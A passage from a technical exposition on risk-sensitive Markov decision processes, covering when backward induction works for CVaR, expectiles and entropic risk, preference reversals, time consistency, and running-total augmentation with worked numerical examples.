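Both conditions are necessary, because if either fails, there is a small decision problem that backward induction solves incorrectly. If independence fails, one such problem leads with probability $\lambda$ to a state where the agent chooses between $\mu$ and $\nu$, and otherwise to $\eta$. Backward induction chooses $\mu$, although $\nu$ gives a better value from the start. If translation fails, the same error occurs in a problem where the agent collects $c$ before choosing between $\mu$ and $\nu$.

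With finitely many outcomes, the conditions are also sufficient. Suppose an agent replaces any plan's continuation in one next state with the best one available there. By translation, this continuation is still the best after the agent adds the reward for reaching that state. By independence, the replacement does not lower the value of the whole mixture. Repeating this for every state, from the last step to the first, produces an optimal plan.

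Any objective of the form $\mathbb{E}[f(Z)]$ passes the independence test, because the expectation under a mixture is the weighted average of the separate expectations. Many such objectives fail the translation test. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the probability that its return is at least 50, and must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. If it has earned nothing, it should gamble, because the sure 0 can't reach the target, but if it has already earned 50, it should take the sure 0, because the gamble would reach the target only with probability 0.6. The best choice depends on the running total, so adding that total to the state repairs the recursion.

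Coherent measures all pass the translation test, because a sure amount shifts every value equally. For CVaR and the expectile, everything depends on independence.

### Preference reversals in the two-state example

Version B of the two-state example directly tests independence. In $s_1$ the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. The third distribution $\eta$ is the sure −100 in $s_2$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

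Take an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.7. Under the risky plan, the worst 0.7 of outcomes consists of −100 with probability 0.5 and −50 with probability 0.2, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.7} = \frac{0.5 \times (-100) + 0.2 \times (-50)}{0.7} = -85.7 .$$

Under the safe plan the −50 becomes 0 and the value is −71.4, so the agent plans to play safe. Once it is in $s_1$, the worst 0.7 of the gamble contains all of the −50 and some of the 100:

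$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.7} = \frac{0.4 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 100}{0.7} = 14.3 .$$

This beats 0, and the agent now wants to gamble.

An agent that maximises the expectile at level 0.2 reverses its preference in the other direction. At the start, it prefers the risky plan, which has an expectile of −72, to the safe plan, which has −80. In $s_1$, it rejects the gamble because the gamble's expectile of −9.1 is worse than 0. The table adds four other objectives.

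| Objective | Risky, from the start | Safe, from the start | Risky, in $s_1$ | Safe, in $s_1$ | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −30 | −50 | 40 | 0 | No |
| CVaR, α = 0.7 | −85.7 | −71.4 | 14.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Expectile, α = 0.2 | −72 | −80 | −9.1 | 0 | Yes |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | −58.7 | −62.0 | 12.8 | 0 | No |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.02 | −72.7 | −71.7 | −7.8 | 0 | No |
| Worst case | −100 | −100 | −50 | 0 | Tie at the start |

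The two reversals have different causes. For CVaR, the tail has probability 0.7, and the payment in $s_2$ takes up 0.5 of it. The remaining 0.2 for outcomes in $s_1$ equals the probability of losing 50, so the prize of 100 does not affect the CVaR. Once the agent knows it is in $s_1$, the tail includes the prize.

For the expectile, the cause is that the reference point, the expectile itself, moves. At level 0.2, outcomes below the expectile get four times the weight of outcomes above it. At the start, the expectile is so low that −50 and 100 both lie above it, so they get equal weight and the gamble is attractive because its mean is 40. In $s_1$ the reference point is close to 0, so the loss of 50 counts four times as much relative to the gain of 100 as it did at the start.

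This can happen even though expectiles are elicitable. Elicitability guarantees that a mixture of two gambles with the same expectile also has that expectile. Independence requires the ranking of two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with a third, which may be far better or worse than both. The −100 in $s_2$ is far worse than anything in $s_1$.

Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel point out the general difficulty in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*. Backward induction ranks the actions in a state before the probability of reaching that state is known, because that probability depends on earlier actions that have not yet been chosen. In version B, let $p$ be the probability of reaching $s_1$, and suppose the agent plans from the start. Under CVaR at 0.7, the gamble is better when $p$ is above 0.75 and the safe payment is better when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.75. Under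 the expectile at 0.2, the gamble is better when $p$ is below about 0.95. So no rule that depends only on being in $s_1$ can be right for every $p$.

An objective has to pass the test in every decision problem, so finding no reversal in one problem proves little. For example, the 0.2-expectile produces no reversal in version A, where $s_2$ pays 10. The agent chooses the safe action both from the start (2 against −3.1) and in $s_1$.

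The worst case in the last row of the table shows why the conditions allow ties by using "at least as high". Both plans have a worst outcome of −100 from the start, so the risky plan is optimal there even though it is clearly worse in $s_1$. Backward induction chooses the safe action in $s_1$ and still produces an optimal plan. Osogami and Morimura (2015) give a similar example in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* and warn that other algorithms may find a plan that is optimal at the start but becomes suboptimal later.

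### What a reversal costs

Osogami and Morimura also show that an agent can lose for certain by always following its latest optimal plan. In their example, a traveller drives from A to C and wants to minimise the average of the worst fifth of journey times. Traffic is busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out only at one of two junctions, B or B′, each ten minutes from A.

| Road | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
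|---|---|---|
| B to C | 50 minutes | 110 minutes |
| B′ to C | 60 minutes | 70 minutes with probability 0.8, otherwise 150 |
| B′ to B | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Going through B gives a worst-fifth average of 120 minutes. Going to B′ and planning to take the direct road if traffic is busy lowers this to 96, so the traveller sets out for B′. If traffic is busy on arrival, the worst fifth of journeys on the direct road takes 150 minutes, while the detour through B always takes 115, so the traveller switches to the detour. In normal traffic the detour is also better, at 55 minutes against 60. The traveller therefore drives from A to B′ to B to C whatever the traffic, which always takes five minutes longer than driving straight through B.

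Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, find a similar effect in a portfolio. An investor with a wealth of 1 can divide it between cash and an asset that either doubles or halves in each of two periods, with equal probability. The objective is half the mean of final wealth plus half its CVaR at level 0.05. The optimal plan is to invest half the money, then move everything into the asset after a rise or into cash after a fall. But an investor who applies the same objective again after a rise prefers cash. Judged from the start, the plan has a value of 1.03, while the investor's actual decisions have a value of 0.94, which is less than the value of 1 from holding cash throughout.

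In both cases the agent loses value because it re-plans. If it commits to its first plan, it gets the best static value any policy can achieve. In version B, committing raises the CVaR agent's value from −85.7 to −71.4 and the expectile agent's from −80 to −72.

Defourny and colleagues object that commitment makes the agent respond to events that can no longer happen. In $s_1$, the committed CVaR agent refuses a gamble with a positive CVaR because of a payment it would have received in $s_2$. The objection is strong when the agent faces the problem once and cares about its prospects from now on. It is weaker when one policy governs many runs, because other runs do end in $s_2$ and a static CVaR describes all of them together. Even then, the agent needs a method other than ordinary backward induction to find the committed plan.

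### Evaluating a fixed policy

Computing the risk of a fixed policy is easier than finding an optimal one. The recursion doesn't have to preserve a ranking of policies, but the values of the next states must still be enough to determine the value of the current state.

For CVaR and the expectile, one number per state is not enough to compute the value from the start. Under the risky policy in version B, the expectiles at level 0.2 are −9.1 in $s_1$ and −100 in $s_2$, and the expectile from the start is −72. Replacing the gamble in $s_1$ with a sure payment of −9.1 leaves both state values unchanged but lowers the value from the start to −81.8. Similarly, for CVaR at level 0.7, replacing the gamble with a sure payment equal to its CVaR, 14.3, raises the CVaR from the start from −85.7 to −67.3.

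Storing several statistics per state sometimes helps. The variance of the return has no recursion by itself, but the mean and the second moment have one together. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the first two moments of the return from a state under a fixed policy, then

$$m_2(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\bigl[\, r^2 + 2\gamma r\, m_1(s') + \gamma^2 m_2(s') \,\bigr],$$

and the variance is $m_2 - m_1^2$. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the values of the set at the next states, together with the reward and the discount factor, always determine its values at the current state.

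Their theorem covers a fixed policy, a discount factor below 1 and finite sets of statistics of the form $\mathbb{E}[h(Z)]$. Such a set is Bellman closed only if it carries the same information as the first $L$ moments, for some $L$. Moving back one step replaces $h(z)$ with $h(r + \gamma z)$, and the new function must be a combination of the old ones. Polynomials meet this condition. For example, expanding $(r+\gamma z)^2$ produces only $z^2$, $z$ and a constant. No other finite family meets it for every shift and rescaling. Without discounting, only shifts matter, so products of powers and exponentials also meet the condition.

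CVaR, quantiles and expectiles do not have the form $\mathbb{E}[h(Z)]$, so they need separate arguments. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to statistics of other forms. It proved that the largest and smallest possible returns are Bellman closed, while a quantile is not, even if the agent also stores any finite number of other statistics. For CVaR, Marthe and colleagues said only that nobody knew of a closed set containing it.

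The agent can still approximate these measures by storing many quantiles for each state. For a finite horizon, Marthe and colleagues bound the resulting error in CVaR. The bound grows with the square of the horizon and is inversely proportional to the number of quantiles. On a chain of 70 steps with 1,000 quantiles, the measured error also grew quadratically with the horizon.

Rowland and colleagues first tried to learn expectiles with an algorithm that treated the next state's stored expectiles as if they were sample returns. The learned distributions collapsed towards a single value after a few steps. The estimates became much more accurate when the algorithm first constructed a distribution whose expectiles matched the stored ones, then used that distribution for the update.

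Backward optimisation can fail even when an objective has an exact recursion for every fixed policy. One example is "mean minus variance/200", which the agent can evaluate exactly from two moments. In version B, the safe plan is better from the start (−62.5 against −68), but the gamble is better in $s_1$ (13 against 0), so backward optimisation chooses the gamble and misses the better plan.

### What an agent can optimise without discounting

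Distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of the return in each state, does not avoid the problem. Marthe and colleagues tested this with an idealised algorithm that stores every distribution exactly, works backwards and chooses the action whose return distribution has the highest $\rho$. In version B with CVaR at 0.7, this algorithm still chooses the gamble in $s_1$, which gives −85.7 from the start. The error comes from choosing too early, so approximating the distributions more accurately cannot remove it.

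They then determined which measures the idealised algorithm can optimise in every problem. They assumed a finite horizon, no discounting and a continuity condition, under which a small average change in the quantiles must produce a small change in $\rho$. CVaR and the expectile both satisfy this condition at positive levels. The only measures the algorithm can optimise in every problem are the mean, the exponential utilities (which include the entropic risk measure) and any increasing function of these.

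The proof applies the two conditions in turn. By the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a continuous measure that satisfies independence must rank distributions by $\mathbb{E}[f(Z)]$ for some function $f$. Translation then determines the shape of $f$. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure amount that the agent values exactly as highly as a fair coin toss between 0 and $h$. Adding $x$ to both must preserve the tie, so

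$$\tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x+h) = f\bigl(x + \varphi(h)\bigr) \quad\text{for all } x .$$

Differentiating once with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $\varphi'(0) = 1/2$. Differentiating again gives

$$f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\, f'(x).$$

The ratio of $f''$ to $f'$ is therefore constant. If it is zero, $f$ is a straight line and the agent maximises the mean. Otherwise $f$ is an exponential, and a negative ratio makes the agent risk-averse.

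The theorem does not cover quantiles, including VaR, because they violate the continuity condition, but they still fail because they violate independence. The theorem does not cover the worst-case objective either, but that objective satisfies both conditions and backward induction can optimise it.

The entropic risk measure therefore has a Bellman equation of its own, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson published in 1972:

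$$V(s) = \max_a \; -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta\,[\,r(s,a,s') + V(s')\,]} .$$

The recursion works because the entropic risk measure has the tower property. By definition, $e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[Z \mid Y]}$ equals $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta Z} \mid Y]$, and averaging this over $Y$ gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta Z}]$. In version B at $\beta = 0.01$, the two states have values 12.8 and −100. Substituting these into the equation gives −58.7, which is also the entropic risk of the whole return.

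### Time-consistent measures of a final payoff

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, reach a similar family of measures without using a decision process. They consider a bounded payoff at the end of a series of independent random events. An observer values the payoff before the events and again as they unfold. Time consistency means that valuing the payoff directly gives the same result as first replacing it with its value at a later date and then valuing that. This is the tower property, with the measure allowed to take a different form at each date.

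Their first theorem covers law-invariant measures that assign every sure amount its own value and strictly increase when the payoff improves. With continuity and a mild technical condition, such a measure is time-consistent exactly when

$$\rho[X] = u^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\bigr)$$

for some increasing function $u$. This family is larger than the one that Marthe and colleagues found, because it includes logarithms and other curved utilities. The results do not conflict. A single final payoff has no rewards along the way, so the translation test never arises.

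The second theorem also requires that adding a sure amount to the payoff shifts the value by that amount. It does not assume continuity, but the measure must be monotone and assign a negative value to any payoff that can only lose. Only the entropic risk measures remain, for every positive or negative risk aversion, with the mean and the worst case as limits. Of these, only the mean and the worst case are coherent. The theorem therefore excludes CVaR, the expectile and EVaR, except at levels where they equal the mean or the worst case.

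The proof compares an unknown measure with an entropic one on a random walk. It starts with a coin toss for a small gain or loss $\varepsilon$ and adds a sure amount so that the unknown measure assigns the toss a value of zero. Some entropic measure also assigns the adjusted toss a value of zero. Repeating the toss produces a random walk, and time consistency implies that both measures assign the walk its starting value when it is stopped by any bounded stopping rule. A suitable stopping rule can reproduce the distribution of any bounded payoff almost exactly. Since both measures depend only on the distribution, they nearly agree on that payoff, and the difference vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

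A law-invariant measure must therefore be additive for independent payoffs if it is time-consistent and adding a sure amount to the payoff shifts its value by that amount. This gives a quick check for other measures. At level 0.1, CVaR and the expectile both fail it on two plays of the earlier lottery. The entropic value at $\beta = 0.01$ passes, with −5.9 for one play and −11.7 for two, which is exactly double before rounding.

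The expectile satisfies a weaker form of consistency. If a continuation has a non-negative expectile in every next state, it also has one now, because the two sides of the balance equation at zero are averages over the next states. The same holds for negative expectiles. Kupper and Schachermayer note that Stefan Weber had studied this kind of consistency and found that it leads to the shortfall risk measures, the family to which the expectile belongs. CVaR lacks this property, as the earlier mixture of two gambles with a CVaR of 0 showed. But this consistency covers only the sign of the expectile. An agent maximising the expectile also has to rank continuations whose expectiles have the same sign, and the reversals occur in those rankings.

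### Uncertain transition probabilities

Benyamine and colleagues ask the same question for uncertain transition probabilities, where $\rho$ applies to the range of expected discounted returns under the possible models. They require a Bellman equation to hold whenever the possible transition probabilities form a convex set and the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about the others.

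Which monotone, law-invariant measures have a Bellman equation depends on how often nature draws the probabilities. If nature draws them anew at every step, only the mean, the worst case and the best case have one. If it draws them once and keeps them, only the worst case and the best case do. If we also require the same continuity that Marthe and colleagues require, only the mean has a Bellman equation when nature draws at every step, and no measure has one when it draws once.

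The mean can fail to satisfy the Bellman equation when an unknown probability is drawn once and kept for every step. Suppose an agent collects a reward of 1 at each step and then continues with unknown probability $X$, drawn once from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the expected return is the average of $1/(1 - X/2)$, or about 1.39. Substituting this value into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives $1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 1.39$, or about 1.35. The results differ because the equation treats the chance of continuing as independent of the value after continuing, but both are high when $X$ is high.

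Their proof shows that the risk measure must have two properties. It must scale in proportion to the outcomes, because discounting rescales the value of the next state. It must also be additive for independent quantities, because the value of a state combines the values of several next states. The entropic risk measure lacks the scaling property. CVaR and the expectile scale correctly but are not additive.

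The four characterisations therefore disagree about entropic risk:

| Result | Question | Discounting | What remains | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland and colleagues | Which finite sets of statistics $\mathbb{E}[h(Z)]$ have a recursion for a fixed policy? | Yes | Moments | Fails |
| Marthe and colleagues | Which continuous measures of the return can an agent optimise backwards over a finite horizon? | No | Mean and exponential utilities | Passes |
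| Kupper and Schachermayer | Which law-invariant measures of a final payoff are time-consistent and shift with sure amounts? | No | Entropic risk, including the mean and the worst case as limits | Passes |
| Benyamine and colleagues | Which monotone, law-invariant measures of model uncertainty have a Bellman equation? | Yes | Worst case and best case, plus the mean with fresh draws | Fails |

### What discounting does to entropic risk

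Entropic risk passes where there is no discounting and fails where there is. The cause is a simple identity. For a sure reward $r$ followed by a return $Z$,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[r + \gamma Z] = r + \gamma\, \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma}[Z] .$$

Discounting shrinks later stakes, and an agent with an exponential utility cares less about risk when the stakes are small. To maximize its utility as measured from the first step, the agent should act at the next step as if its risk aversion were $\beta\gamma$, then $\beta\gamma^2$, and so on. The ordinary Bellman equation instead uses the same $\beta$ at every step. In the terms of Rowland and colleagues, a set containing one exponential would need infinitely many others to be closed.

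Version B shows the effect if the payments arrive one step after the start and $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent with $\beta = 0.02$ should plan as if its risk aversion in $s_1$ were 0.01. At that level the gamble is better, and the discounted values from the start are −29.4 for the risky plan and −31.0 for the safe one. If the agent reaches $s_1$ and replans with $\beta = 0.02$, it prefers the safe payment, because the gamble is now worth −7.8. This reversal does not occur in the undiscounted problem.

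The agent can avoid the reversal by keeping track of time. Marthe and colleagues credit Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel with a method from 1987 that changes the utility at each step. Written with the entropic risk measure, the recursion is

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \; \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^t}\bigl[\, r(s,a,S_{t+1}) + \gamma V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \,\bigr].$$

This optimises the static objective exactly over a finite horizon, using only the original states and the step number. The optimal policy is no longer stationary, so the agent may act differently in the same state at different times. The agent becomes less cautious over time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its effective risk aversion falls to less than a tenth of its initial value after 22 steps.

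## Optimising the risk of the total return by tracking accumulated reward

For discounted entropic risk, the recursion works if the agent tracks the step number. For CVaR and the expectile, the agent must also track the reward it has collected so far. Once the state includes this accumulated reward, backward induction solves both static objectives exactly, apart from a search over a single number at the start.

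### The procedure for CVaR

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to optimise static CVaR by dynamic programming. They work with costs. For rewards, the method starts from the optimisation formula for CVaR:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \max_y \Bigl\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - Z)_+\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

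We can swap the maximum over policies and the maximum over $y$, so the agent can first fix $y$ and then find the best policy for it. Here $y$ acts as a target for the return, and the inner problem is to minimise the mean shortfall below it. The mean shortfall is an expectation, so it has the tower property. But the shortfall depends on the whole return, including rewards received before the current state.

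The agent therefore adds to its state a number $x$, the amount by which its rewards so far exceed the target. This is running-total augmentation. The surplus $x$ starts at $-y$ and changes at each step by

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t + r_t}{\gamma} .$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the surplus in the units of the next step, where a reward of 1 adds less to the return. Without discounting, $x$ is simply the running total minus the target. After the last step, $\gamma^T x_T = Z - y$, so the agent can read the final shortfall from $x_T$. The recursion is

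$$U_T(s,x) = \min(x, 0), \qquad U_t(s,x) = \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{t+1}\Bigl(s', \frac{x + r(s,a,s')}{\gamma}\Bigr).$$

The value $U_0(s_0, -y)$ is the negative of the smallest mean shortfall below the target $y$. The best CVaR is the maximum of $y + U_0(s_0,-y)/\alpha$ over all targets $y$.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent gains nothing by randomising or by remembering more of the history than the current state and the surplus. An optimal target and policy exist under compactness and continuity conditions, which always hold with finitely many states and actions.

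### Solving version A

In version A of the two-state example, the agent chooses in $s_1$ between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. In $s_2$ it receives 10. The table shows the mean shortfall in each state for several targets, and the resulting objective at level 0.5.

| Target y | Risky, in $s_1$ | Safe, in $s_1$ | In $s_2$ | Better action | Objective |
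|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Safe | −20 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Safe | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | 0 | Safe | 0 |
| 30 | 32 | 30 | 20 | Safe | −20 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | Risky | −30 |

The objective reaches its maximum value of 0 at every target between 0 and 10, and the safe action is optimal at these targets. The safe action has a CVaR of 0, compared with −14 for the risky action.

The agent should play safe if it is less than 33.3 short of its target and gamble if it is further behind. In version A the agent has collected nothing when it chooses, so the surplus adds no information beyond the target. The surplus does add information in a variation where the agent always reaches $s_1$ but first collects either 40 or nothing, with equal probability. At level 0.5 the best target is 40. If the agent has collected 40, it is already at the target and the safe action leaves no shortfall.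 If it has collected nothing, the safe action leaves a shortfall of 40 and the gamble leaves a mean shortfall of 36. The optimal policy plays safe after collecting 40 and gambles after collecting nothing. Its CVaR is 4, compared with 0 for always playing safe and −4 for always gambling. A policy that depends only on the state cannot choose differently in the two cases.

### Why a fixed target prevents reversals

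The procedure also shows that the preference reversal in version B, where $s_2$ gives a reward of −100, comes entirely from resetting the target. At level 0.7 the best target from the start is 0. With this target, the gamble in $s_1$ has a mean shortfall of 20 and the safe action has none, so the agent takes the safe action and gets the committed value of −71.4. An agent that plans afresh in $s_1$ raises its target to 100. The mean shortfall is then 60 for the gamble and 100 for the safe action, so the agent chooses the gamble.

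Bäuerle and Ott therefore suggest that a decision-maker could choose the target $y$ instead of the level $\alpha$. The problem is then an ordinary expected-utility problem on the enlarged state, and its solution is time-consistent. This partly answers the objection of Defourny and colleagues that a committed agent responds to events that can no longer happen. Once the target is fixed, the action in $s_1$ depends only on the surplus and what can still happen. The payment in $s_2$ affects only the choice of target. But an agent that wants to maximise CVaR at a stated level must still make that choice, so the objection still applies to that objective.

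### Searching over targets

The objective can have several local peaks as the target varies. For a fixed policy, the objective is concave in the target, but the best policy changes with the target, and a maximum of concave functions need not be concave. Version A at level 0.8 has two peaks. The objective is 3.75 at target 10, where the agent takes the safe action, falls to −2.1 at target 33.3, and rises to 6.25 at target 100, where the agent gambles. A local search that starts from a low target would stop at 10 and return the wrong policy.

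A grid search avoids this. Bäuerle and Ott show that the objective changes by at most $1 + 1/\alpha$ for each unit change in the target. At level 0.05 this limit is 21, so a grid of targets 0.1 apart comes within 1.05 of the best CVaR. They count a separate decision problem for each target, but the recursion for $U$ can cover all targets in one pass because a target only sets the starting value of $x$. The recursion doesn't contain $\alpha$, so the same pass works for every risk level.

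The amount of computation grows with the number of values that $x$ can take. With no discounting and whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, there are at most 401 possible running totals after 20 steps. With arbitrary rewards or with discounting, almost every history can produce a different total, so the agent has to round the total.

Bäuerle and Ott illustrate the effect of the risk level $\alpha$ with a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with a 0.8 chance of winning the stake. At $\alpha = 0.877$ the gambler should bet everything each time, and ends with either 0 or 160. At $\alpha = 0.025$ the gambler should never bet. Between these levels, the range of final capital narrows as $\alpha$ falls.

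### The same procedure for the expectile

The expectile has a similar procedure, which starts from the balance equation. For a trial value $e$, let

$$M(e) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha (Z - e)_+ - (1-\alpha)(e - Z)_+\bigr].$$

For any policy, the expectation falls as $e$ rises and is zero when $e$ is the expectile of that policy's return. So $M(e)$ is non-negative exactly when some policy has an expectile of at least $e$. $M$ also falls as $e$ rises and crosses zero at the best achievable expectile. Any policy that attains the maximum at that point is optimal.

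To compute $M(e)$, the agent uses the recursion for $U$ with $x_0 = -e$ and a different function at the end:

$$U_T(s,x) = \alpha \max(x,0) + (1-\alpha)\min(x,0).$$

Discounting causes no difficulty, because multiplying $x$ by a positive number multiplies this function by the same number.

$M$ crosses zero only once, so bisection finds the crossing. In version A the return lies between −50 and 100, so the first trial is the midpoint, 25. The table gives the expected value of the function in each state at level 0.2.

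| Trial e | Risky, in $s_1$ | Safe, in $s_1$ | In $s_2$ | M(e) | The best expectile is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −15 | −20 | −12 | −13.5 | Lower |
| −12.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Higher |
| 6.25 | −6.75 | −5 | 0.75 | −2.13 | Lower |
| −3.13 | −2.63 | 0.63 | 2.63 | 1.63 | Higher |
| 1.56 | −4.69 | −1.25 | 1.69 | 0.22 | Higher |
| 2 (limit) | −4.88 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | Equal to 2 |

The safe action gives the best expectile, which is 2. Fourteen trials would narrow the interval from its original length of 150 to less than 0.01. If $M(e)$ is non-negative, the policy that attains it has an expectile of at least $e$, so there is always a known policy whose expectile is at least the lower end of the interval.

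A quicker method replaces each trial value with the exact expectile of the policy just found. In version A, a trial value of 25 leads to the risky action, whose expectile is −3.1. Using −3.1 as the next trial value leads to the safe action, whose expectile is 2. At 2, $M$ is zero and the search ends. The search always ends if there are finitely many policies, because each new policy has a higher expectile than the last until none is better.

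*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) supports the inner step. It gives general conditions under which running-total augmentation can maximise the expectation of a function of the return, and the function used here meets these conditions. The outer search follows from the balance equation and because $M$ is decreasing.

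The function also shows how the two objectives differ. It is equal to

$$\alpha (Z - e) - (1 - 2\alpha)(e - Z)_+ ,$$

so for a fixed $e$ the expectile agent maximises a weighted difference between the mean return and the mean shortfall. The CVaR agent considers only the shortfall. Because $\alpha$ appears in the weights, the expectile needs a separate backward pass for each risk level.

### Two faults of the recursion in long problems

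With an infinite horizon there is no last step at which to evaluate the shortfall. The recursion for CVaR becomes an equation for a single function:

$$U(s,x) = \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U\Bigl(s', \frac{x + r(s,a,s')}{\gamma}\Bigr).$$

The reward now appears only inside the update of $x$, so the equation has an unwanted solution, $U = 0$. Bäuerle and Ott exclude it by admitting only functions that rise with $x$ at a rate of at most 1, equal $x$ plus a constant when $x$ is very low, and are zero when $x$ is high. Within this class the operation is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and its only fixed point is the correct value. Repeated substitution starting from $\min(x,0)$ therefore converges to that value, and a stationary policy on the enlarged state is optimal for the best target.

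Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that zero is the only fixed point among bounded functions, which lie outside the required class. An algorithm that initialises its table at zero, as many do, therefore stays there. The correct value is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the target rises. A learning algorithm that approximates $U$ with a neural network has no obvious way to keep its estimates in that class.

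The other fault affects learning from samples. In a finite-horizon problem, the agent receives a signal only at the end, when it learns its shortfall. It then has to work out which earlier actions caused the shortfall, even if the original problem had an informative reward at every step. With an infinite horizon, the agent never receives the signal.

### A reward at every step

Muni and colleagues repair both faults by subtracting the current shortfall from the value. Their new value function is $\bar V(s,x) = U(s,x) - \min(x,0)$, the expected change in the shortfall from now on. It satisfies

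$$\bar V(s,x) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \Bigl[\, \tilde r + \gamma \bar V\Bigl(s', \frac{x + r}{\gamma}\Bigr) \Bigr], \qquad \tilde r = \min(x + r, 0) - \min(x, 0).$$

The new reward $\tilde r$ is negative when the agent falls further below the target and positive when the agent moves back towards it. While the agent stays above the target, $\tilde r$ is zero, regardless of the rewards collected.

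Their example has rewards of 1, −3 and 1, followed by zeros, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a target of 0:

| Step | Reward r | Surplus x | Reward in the standard recursion | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1 the agent is 2 ahead and loses 3, so the new reward counts only the last unit of the loss. The discounted sum of the new rewards is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The discounted return, 1 − 1.5 + 0.25, is also −0.25, so the sum equals the final shortfall. This holds for any sequence of rewards, because each step's new reward includes the shortfall left after that step and the next step subtracts the same amount, so all terms except the first and last cancel.

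The new operation is a contraction with factor $\gamma$ on all bounded functions, and $\bar V$ is its only fixed point. Value iteration therefore converges from any bounded starting guess, including zero. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, $\bar V$ never exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. It is also constant in $x$ beyond that distance from zero. There the agent is either certain to reach its target, so nothing matters, or certain to miss it, so it maximises the mean. The algorithm can therefore clip $x$ to this interval without changing the solution. In the example the interval runs from −6 to 6, although $x$ itself would double at every step after the third. The best CVaR is

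$$\max_y \Bigl\{\, y - \frac{y_+}{\alpha} + \frac{\bar V(s_0, -y)}{\alpha} \Bigr\}.$$

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same construction for a general function $f$ of the total over a finite horizon, with $f(x + r) - f(x)$ as the reward at each step. The construction also works for the discounted expectile. The function in the expectile's inner problem scales with $x$, so the terms still cancel, and its slope never exceeds $1-\alpha$, so the value stays bounded.

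### Rounding the running total

The surplus is a continuous quantity, so a tabular algorithm has to round it to a grid. Muni and colleagues round it in both directions. If no reward is positive, rounding down after every step gives a lower bound on the value and rounding up gives an upper bound. Their assumption about the rewards costs little, because subtracting a constant from every reward shifts the CVaR of every policy equally. With a grid spacing of $\Delta$, each bound on the best CVaR is within

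$$\frac{\gamma \Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the true value. The policy from the downward rounding also achieves at least its own lower bound. The two computations therefore produce a usable policy with a guaranteed limit on how far it is from optimal.

The bound requires many grid points when the discount factor is close to 1 or the level is low. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, returns lie between −10 and 10, and an error of at most 0.5 requires a spacing of 1/180, or about 3,600 grid points for each state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the range is ten times wider, and an error of at most 5 requires about 39,600 points. The level has a milder effect, since halving $\alpha$ only doubles the number of points. A different augmentation stores a risk level instead of the surplus. The risk level lies between 0 and 1 whatever the rewards, but this augmentation does not solve the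 CVaR problem correctly.

### Q-learning on the enlarged state

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from observed transitions, without a model of the probabilities. The enlarged state would seem to make this much slower, since the agent has to learn about every state at every surplus. Muni and colleagues avoid most of the extra cost. When the agent observes a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it can calculate what the new surplus would have been for every old one. A single observed transition therefore updates the whole grid:

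$$Q(s,x,a) \leftarrow Q(s,x,a) + \eta\,\Bigl[\, \tilde r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', x', a') - Q(s,x,a) \Bigr] \quad\text{for every grid point } x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $x'$ is the rounded and clipped value of $(x+r)/\gamma$. The estimates converge with probability one to the solution of the rounded problem. The proof requires the usual conditions on step sizes and infinitely many visits to every pair of original state and action, but not to every surplus.

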